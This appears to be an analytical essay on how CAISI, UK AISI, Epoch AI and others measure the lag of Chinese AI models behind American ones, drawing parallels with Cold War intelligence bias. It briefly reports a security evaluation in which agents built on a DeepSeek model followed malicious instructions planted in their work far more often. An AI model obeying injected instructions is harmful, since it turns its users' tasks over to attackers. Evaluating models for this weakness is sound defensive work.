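In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (The Record, November 2026). The committees had an incentive to find a threat. The Select Committee's founding chairman said it was designed to "win this new Cold War with Communist China", and Rosenberg notes that bodies set up to deal with a threat have reasons to keep it looking serious.

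The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and also received classified briefings. They cite an American developer's report from September 2026 that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

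The American developer competes with Zhipu and would gain from limits on Chinese models, so its claim alone would not be enough evidence. But it was also admitting that a rival had caught up with a leading American model, which a company has no obvious reason to advertise. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports the claim that the model is strong but doesn't show that it equals Mythos Preview.

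The case for restrictions rests only partly on that comparison. The chairmen also argue that American companies may come to depend on Chinese models that are hard to trace and replace, and they compare this with the $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. Companies can come to depend on a model that lags if it is cheap and good enough. On capability, though, the chairmen present Chinese progress both as a danger and as largely the product of copying from American models. Both claims may be true, but because both support restrictions, it is hard to think of a test score for a Chinese model that would have led the committees to recommend fewer of them.

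### Negotiations and the test ban

Intelligence estimates can affect arms negotiations because negotiators use them to judge which weapons to count, whether the other side is keeping its promises, and whether they could detect cheating. During US-Soviet talks on limiting long-range weapons in the 1970s, Air Force intelligence and the Defense Department argued that the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the US. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had built it for targets closer to home, and the Soviets eventually used it that way.

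The dispute over nuclear testing is better documented and shows how a technical correction can lead to political accusations. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the yield of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached stations abroad. They had worked out the relation between wave size and yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test sites weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The US had known about this problem since the 1960s. When it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

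van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe what happened next. In its general form, the formula was

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

where *M* is the size of the seismic signal, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants from past tests. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed that the Air Force's monitoring service needed a correction for Soviet sites, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. It wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

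Suppose a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like 300 without any correction. The full correction would halve the reading to 150. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, applying only half the correction divides the reading by the square root of two, which gives about 212 kilotons and makes the test look like a clear violation. From 1981 to 1990, American governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although a series of reviews found no technical basis for the charge. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also traced the accusations to a failure to allow for differences between the test sites.

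Officials then misused the remaining uncertainty. The government described its seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300, as if the Soviet Union could exploit the whole range. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading 150 or less was under 1 in 40. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both reading that low was under 1 in 1,600. Each test would also be just as likely to read above 600 kilotons as below 150.

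The random part of the error was also easy to reduce. Combining *Z* independent methods that are each accurate to a factor *K* gives an uncertainty factor of

*F* = exp(ln *K* / √*Z*)

With *K* at two, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Correcting the systematic error required calibrating the formula against Soviet tests of known yield. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both sides had ratified it, but the US did not ratify it until 1990.

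President Reagan instead asked for a new method, CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried beside the bomb to measure the shock wave. It can only measure tests that a country announces in advance, so it is useless for policing a complete ban. A former Defense Department official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed this limitation, because time spent on CORRTEX would help them resist demands for such a ban. In a joint trial that year, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet seismic reading was 140 kilotons, and the American ambassador insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit.

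Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group, and both clearly wanted more limits on testing. Opponents of such limits thought the bias ran the opposite way. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accuses the Carter administration, which wanted a complete ban, of withholding facts and misleading the public about large Soviet tests. A government that wants an agreement does have a reason to find the other side compliant. But in this case, yields the Soviet Union published in 1989 support the seismologists. For the four tests that outsiders could check, measurements from a station in Norway were accurate to within 30%, the same accuracy the government claimed for CORRTEX.

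The length of the American lead over China is AI policy's equivalent of the kiloton reading. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, when the US introduced its first export controls on advanced chips. By July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, it seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. Opponents of export controls can use a short lead to argue that the controls have failed, and supporters can use it to argue that the US needs tighter ones. A short lead would also strengthen China's position in talks about limits on AI, since the US would have less to gain from waiting.

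A lead in AI is easier to fake than a nuclear explosion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that countries could exaggerate their progress and provoke rivals into costly attempts to match it, much as Khrushchev did.

### How to separate bias from error

Honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its record on 17 new or modernised Soviet weapon systems. According to Garthoff, the agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated that of only one. If each of those 11 errors had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least ten overestimates would have been about 0.6%. The errors were not fully independent, since the same people used the same methods, but the imbalance is still too large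 to ignore.

Bias in an assessment does not prove that anyone applied pressure. By 1982, CIA analysts had found that each forecast for a single Soviet weapon looked reasonable, but building all of the weapons would have required far more money than the Soviet Union was likely to spend. The total could therefore be too high without anyone wanting it to be. Politics or habit may still have kept the error from being corrected. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but the national estimate went out without it.

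Estimates can also stay too low for years. From 1963 to 1968 the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and kept forecasting that its build-up would level off. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes this error to a failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. In 1964 even the Air Force forecast at most 900 ICBMs by 1970, but the actual number was 1,371. An agency inflating the threat to win money is unlikely to have forecast so few, so this case supports Jervis's view that shared assumptions can matter more than interests.

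Analysts made a similar mistake about weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 medium-range missile launchers, but it built 709. They thought the Soviets would prioritize weapons that could reach the US, because American planners cared most about weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. Lessons from history can also become such assumptions. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used the missile gap to caution against talk of an "AI gap" with China, and pointed to the West's dominance in chips, research and talent. The advantage in chips has lasted, but the best Chinese models have since come much closer to the best Western ones.

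It also helps to check whether findings change when policy does. In February 1990, as the US prepared to ratify the test ban treaty, the government stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That change fits a political explanation. New satellite photographs explain the timing of the missile gap's collapse in September 1961 better than politics does. The collapse came eight months after Kennedy took office, but he had campaigned on the gap, so its disappearance was awkward for him. A finding that changes along with policy is therefore suspicious mainly when no new evidence accompanied the change.

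A finding that embarrasses the government is a good sign that the analysts are independent. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, seeking more money for defence, cited CIA figures that showed Soviet military spending growing by 4–5% a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that the rate since 1976 had been about 2%, and that spending on new weapons had barely grown. Officials such as the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, then stopped mentioning the subject. The bias came from officials' choice of which findings to repeat, rather than from the analysts' work.

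Agreement between bodies with different interests is even stronger evidence, provided they don't share the same sources and assumptions. Many governments, including some that opposed the war, wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. During the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy interpreted much the same evidence differently from the Air Force, which should have warned politicians that the Air Force's high estimate of Soviet missiles depended on assumptions.

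Estimates of China's position in AI disagree in a similar way. On cyber skills, the House chairmen's example implies a lag of about five months. "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives a slightly longer lag, and Epoch's donors have less obvious reasons to want limits on Chinese models. The two figures are close enough that the difference may come from the choice of models and tests. Chow's "weeks" refers to models in general, so it doesn't contradict either figure. Officials can therefore use existing estimates either to alarm Congress, by quoting "weeks", or to reassure it, by quoting seven months.

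## How the US government measures the gap with Chinese models

CAISI produces the US government's main public estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. It often gives the gap as a capability lag, the time between a model's release and the release of the earlier rival model it matches. In May 2026, for example, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released that April, about eight months behind the best American models. V4 had performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

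CAISI has to estimate the lag because nobody can observe it directly. It chooses and runs tests, combines each model's scores into a single number, and looks for an American model with a number similar to the Chinese model's. Different choices at any of these steps could have made the estimated lag longer or shorter.

### From test scores to months

For V4, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 hard "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a program to find hidden text. The two software engineering benchmarks are SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs, and PortBench, in which they rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience contain difficult science questions, ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract reasoning puzzles, and the other three benchmarks are sets of competition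 math problems. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used, so models are unlikely to have trained on either.

CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own cloud servers with the settings their developers recommend. For tasks with many steps, a model also needs a scaffold, which is the software that lets it use tools and act on the results. Every model gets the same simple scaffold on most of these tasks, and a limit on how much text it can read and write. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula for that limit:

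weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is the text the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text it reads once, while total input counts the same text again every time the scaffold resends it. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique tokens, with a total input of 10 million, uses 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 limit for SWE-Bench Verified. PortBench and CTF-Archive have a limit of 1 million.

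To combine the results, CAISI adapts item response theory, a method for scoring exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

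where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If the model's ability is one unit higher it is 73%, and if two units higher, 88%. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in their difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which in May covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

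CAISI then converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4. One unit of θ equals about 174 points.

Finally, CAISI plots the models' scores against their release dates. It can then measure the lag as the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model with the closest score. It also draws a trend line for each country through the models that beat all of that country's earlier ones, and the horizontal distance between the two lines is another measure of the lag.

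### What drove the DeepSeek V4 result

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within days of V4, scored 1260, and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1, so V4's are about 0.28 to 1, and it has about a 22% chance of success.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, so more than half of the 460-point gap came from less than three months of American progress. V4 would have about a 56% chance of solving a task that Opus 4.6 solves 80% of the time.

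The scores below are CAISI's. The weights follow from its rule, assuming it applied that rule to the nine benchmarks in the V4 report.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
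| FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive and PortBench account for half the weight, and V4 trailed GPT-5.5 on them by 33 to 39 percentage points. On the other six benchmarks, it never trailed by more than 7 points. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

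The mathematics tests also have less influence than their weight suggests, because the leading models solve nearly all the tasks. In the one-parameter model, the information a task gives about an AI model's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the AI model solves the task. This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time, but only about 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time.

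Older results also suggest that a few hard benchmarks account for the eight months. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model includes GPT-5's scores on four benchmarks that the V4 report also uses. V4 scored higher than GPT-5 on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% against 92% on SMT. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, which would make the comparison less exact. If the set-ups were similar, V4 must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests to tie with it overall.

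The odds ratio of 14 applies to single tasks and is easy to misapply to overall scores. On CTF-Archive, where the gap in percentage points is widest, the odds ratio between the overall scores is only about 5. Benchmarks include easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither does, which bring the overall scores closer together. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 30 impossible ones and 30 that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time and V4 22% of the time. GPT-5.5 would score 64% and V4 about 47%, an odds ratio of only about 2.

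### Criticism of the V4 report

DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a more favourable picture. It compares V4 with leading models on 22 tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, web search and other skills, but leaves out ARC-AGI-2 and cyber tests. V4 came first on three of the 22. CAISI took these results to mean that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

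DeepSeek claimed less for V4 than CAISI's comparison implies. It wrote that V4's results on reasoning tests suggest it trails the best models by about 3 to 6 months, and it published some results in which V4 clearly lost, such as 58% against 76% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek's estimate therefore differs from CAISI's by two to five months, not the six implied by the comparison.

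CAISI's use of private tests may explain much of that difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, which fits CAISI's figure almost exactly, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which fits DeepSeek's. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. If so, CAISI's private tests give a better idea of how V4 would handle unfamiliar work.

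Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, though. In May, CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench. CAISI also runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches American ones through cloud services, so if any private questions have leaked to developers, American developers are more likely to have seen them. There is no evidence of a leak, but the ARC Prize Foundation calls its puzzles "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them.

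V4 completed only some of the 285 puzzles in its cyber benchmark, and CAISI used the item response model to estimate its score on the full set. This method is reasonable if the completed puzzles are typical, but CAISI doesn't say how many there were or how it chose them. The benchmark was V4's only cyber test in the report and carried a fifth of the total weight.

CAISI has good replies to some of these doubts. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results, although it doesn't link to a dated plan that outsiders could check. It also reproduced DeepSeek's 90% score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a serious mistake in running the model unlikely.

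On SWE-Bench Verified, however, CAISI scored V4 at 74%, while DeepSeek reported 81%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limit. But its score for Opus 4.6 was only about 2 points lower than the one in DeepSeek's report (79% versus 81%), compared with about 7 points for V4. Giving every model the same scaffold makes a test consistent, but some models may depend more than others on a scaffold built for them.

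CAISI's statistical method also simplifies a good deal. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. CAISI had data on 35 models, whereas an exam may have thousands of students. A single ability score also hides uneven skills. V4, for example, was close to the top in mathematics but far from it in cyber.

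In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results, which supports CAISI's general approach. They also show how such models can break down the sources of variation in scores and estimate each task's difficulty. CAISI published neither the breakdown nor the difficulty estimates for V4. It gives V4's score as 800 ± 28, a margin of less than a month in either direction at the pace of American progress between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. That margin doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, which probably matters more.

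The cost comparison depends heavily on which American model V4 is compared with. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which has similar cyber skills. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. By excluding expensive American models, CAISI made V4's price advantage look small. Still, it reported that V4 was usually cheaper, which an agency writing only to please its superiors would probably have left out.

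The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening, with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying about the same. This disagreement is a good reason to examine CAISI's tests, but it doesn't show that politics influenced them. The two organisations used different benchmarks, and using private tests can by itself add several months to the measured lag.

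### The reports from 2025 and 2026

CAISI's other reports on Chinese models cover different skills and don't all give a lag. The lags in brackets in the last column are derived from the release dates.

| Published | Chinese model | What CAISI tested | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two older models | 19 benchmarks of capability, security and censorship | Behind the best American model on almost every capability benchmark |
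| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science, mathematics and censorship | Behind the leading American models, especially in cyber and software |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, including abstract reasoning | Similar to GPT-5 (8 months) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains, security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2 (6 months); in cyber, to Opus 4.6 (4 months) |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber only | "Significantly below" the leading cyber models |

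NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who introduced the September 2025 report with the claim that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The findings below his statement are more mixed. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0%, according to results CAISI published in December.

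Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's weakness shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous, but weakness alone doesn't make a model dangerous. The security tests provided stronger evidence for his conclusion. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

Politicians soon used the findings. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The article also reports that in September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 was usually cheaper than the next version of GPT-5 mini.

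CAISI's December report describes Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. Yet the largest gains in the report's table are in those domains. The score on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, and scores on the two mathematics tests rose by about 7 points. Kimi K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. It made no gain on the other cyber benchmark, so "modest" may be a fair description of the average, but it's hard to see why CAISI singled out these two domains.

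By July 2026 CAISI was writing more carefully. Its report on GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared each finding with the developer's claim and used "probably" where the evidence was incomplete. CAISI also used a prompt that Zhipu recommends for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. Near a perfect score, that is a large difference on the Elo-like scale. A fall from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.6, or about 220 points.

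### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. The model topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the US therefore shouldn't slow down AI with too much regulation.

A week later, the British and American institutes published much less impressive results for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most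 serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results show what the models can do against a weak target.

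Sacks's argument doesn't directly contradict these results, because it concerns the general AI race and they concern hacking. But in less than a year, officials had argued against foreign models on the grounds that Chinese AI was weak, and against regulation on the grounds that it was strong. The test scores support parts of both arguments but don't settle what the government should do.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests that this could explain the pattern of scores. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would pick up general skills but little about attacks. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. Chinese models aren't always weaker in cyber, since GLM-5.2 lagged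 less there than it did overall.

In the joint test, the institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. The model's overall cyber score therefore rests on ExploitBench alone, and the institutes give it a wider margin of error. They also tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare how capable the two countries' models are. But it exaggerates the gap in what an attacker can use, because the public gets the American models with those safeguards on.

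Even this one benchmark gave different results in the same month. CAISI's own report put GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench at 21.4%, with an error of 0.9 points, and the joint figure two weeks later was 24.4%. If both measurements had errors of that size, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50, so the set-up may have changed.

### Whether the lag or the test suite changed

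The lag in CAISI's reports fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, although the two models came out less than two months apart. CAISI also changed the tests between the two reports, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that China was catching up quickly. It removed abstract reasoning, one of the domains in which V4 had done worst against GPT-5.5, and added ExploitBench to the cyber domain. This left four domains instead of five, each counting for a quarter of the total.

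GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4 on the benchmarks used to test both models. It scored 39% on CTF-Archive, against an estimated 32% for V4, but 42% on PortBench, against V4's 44%. The other six scores were all within about two points. Yet GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, while V4 had matched GPT-5, released four months earlier. Such a small improvement is unlikely to explain all of that four-month difference, so the new tests probably explain a good part of it.

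CAISI doesn't explain why it dropped abstract reasoning. The reason may be innocent, since CAISI had technical problems with ARC-AGI-2 when it tested GPT-5.4 mini in May, and its December 2025 report used the same four domains as the July one. The size of the effect depends on GPT-5's and GPT-5.2's ARC-AGI-2 scores, which CAISI doesn't give in its V4 and GLM-5.2 reports. Recalculating V4's lag with the July benchmarks would separate the effect of the tests from real progress.

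The evidence of a shrinking gap is better in cyber, because UK AISI compared models over time on the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. V4 matched a model released five months earlier and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, whereas open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On the network attack, however, GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months, and V4 did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

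CAISI's cyber lag for GLM-5.2 was also about four months. The two institutes work together, but they used different tasks, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. When UK AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per attempt and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. The four-month figure therefore doesn't seem to depend on a low token limit.

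Evaluators can't keep the same tests forever, because old tests become too easy, as the mathematics ones in CAISI's suite nearly have. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap across different periods of AI development. An evaluator can preserve the trend when it replaces tests by running some models on both the old and new sets and publishing both results.

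### Why other estimates differ

Other estimates of the gap mostly fall between three and eight months. Part of the range comes from how evaluators choose which US model to match with a Chinese one. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 all score between 149.7 and 150.0. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the other two in November. A Chinese model that scored 150 in late April 2026 would therefore be more than eight months behind GPT-5 but only five months behind Opus 4.5. CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5 on its full suite, and UK AISI matched it to Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks.

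Epoch AI avoids that choice by taking the best open model on each day and counting back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Between January and May 2026, the average gap was four months. This rule favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average gap of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

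Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and some American companies release open ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, so the average reflects that early period as much as the present.

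Some estimates depend on which scores an author uses. In *Prediction*, a June 2026 post from a company that runs AI models for customers, Dborin found that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking on Artificial Analysis's main index but had stayed at just under five months on an average of 18 benchmarks. In the post's title, Dborin predicted a frontier open model on 3 December 2026. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

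A model can also trail the leader by only a short time and still score much lower. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. When American models improve quickly, a rival can score far below the leader and still match a model only a few months old. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, and the benchmarks it added put Chinese models slightly further behind. The article estimates that the lag could grow to nine months as the US tightens access to chips and American companies make distillation harder.

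Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found a four-month gap in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The highest estimate, from Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, puts open models 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
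| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed, general | 3 months on average since 2023 | Depends on donors |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | China and US, general | 7 months | Depends on donors |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Spring 2026 | V4 and the best models, reasoning | 3–6 months | Sells the model |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 and American models, five domains | 8 months | Has a mandate to promote American AI |
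| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open and closed, general | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Depends on donors |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four domains | 6 months | Has a mandate to promote American AI |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed, cyber | 4–7 months | Wants defenders to prepare |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed, general | 4 months | Favours open software |
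| Raschka | December 2026 | Open and closed, general | 93 days | Writes about building language models |

The interests of the organizations making the estimates explain some of this pattern. DeepSeek's range is lower than CAISI's figure for the same model, and Mozilla's estimate is at the lower end. But Epoch has no model to sell, and its estimates range from three to seven months depending on the period, the groups of models and the matching rule. Epoch also warns that its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their best models.

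## What official reports leave out, and who decides

Estimates of how far China lags in AI disagree, but because they are published, readers can compare them and look for mistakes. Readers can't do that when an agency leaves a subject out. Officials can mislead the public by omission without writing a false sentence, and omissions are easy to miss.

### How to find a gap and explain it

Every report leaves out most subjects, so an omission is informative only if readers had reason to expect the subject to be covered. The best reason is usually that earlier editions covered it. Another is that a law or an order required the agency to cover it. If neither applies, a reader can look at what an ally has published on the subject, though the ally may face different threats and has its own interests.

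Officials may leave a subject out because it is secret, they have no evidence, they lack the staff, or it conflicts with policy. Each cause tends to leave different evidence. If a subject is secret, the agency should still brief people cleared to hear about it, such as the intelligence committees of Congress. If analysts looked and found nothing, they can usually say so, and outsiders with their own data should also find little. Staff shortages tend to make a whole report thinner and later, and rarely remove just one subject. Policy is the more likely cause when leaders have publicly attacked the missing subject and the report still covers closely related ones.

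The causes are also hard to separate because one can lead to another. A leader who dislikes a subject can dismiss the people who study it, and the agency then really does lack staff and, before long, evidence.

### Foreign interference in elections

In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment omitted foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). The 2025 edition, published two months into President Trump's second term, still described Chinese and Russian "malign influence" under separate headings. It said that Moscow probably sees a benefit in trying to influence American elections whether or not the results change, because doubt about the electoral system is one of its goals.

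In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community no longer describes attempts to sway American voters, though it still describes Russian influence campaigns in the Balkans and jihadist propaganda aimed at Westerners. The agencies rearranged the edition by type of threat and region, which was bound to move some passages, but the new layout has chapters on military, space, cyber and weapons threats and none on influence.

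The assessment mostly covers the year ahead, which included the congressional elections of November 2026. CNN's *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle* (2023) describes a declassified assessment that all four countries tried to interfere in the 2022 midterms. A reader in March 2026 would therefore have expected at least a sentence on foreign election interference.

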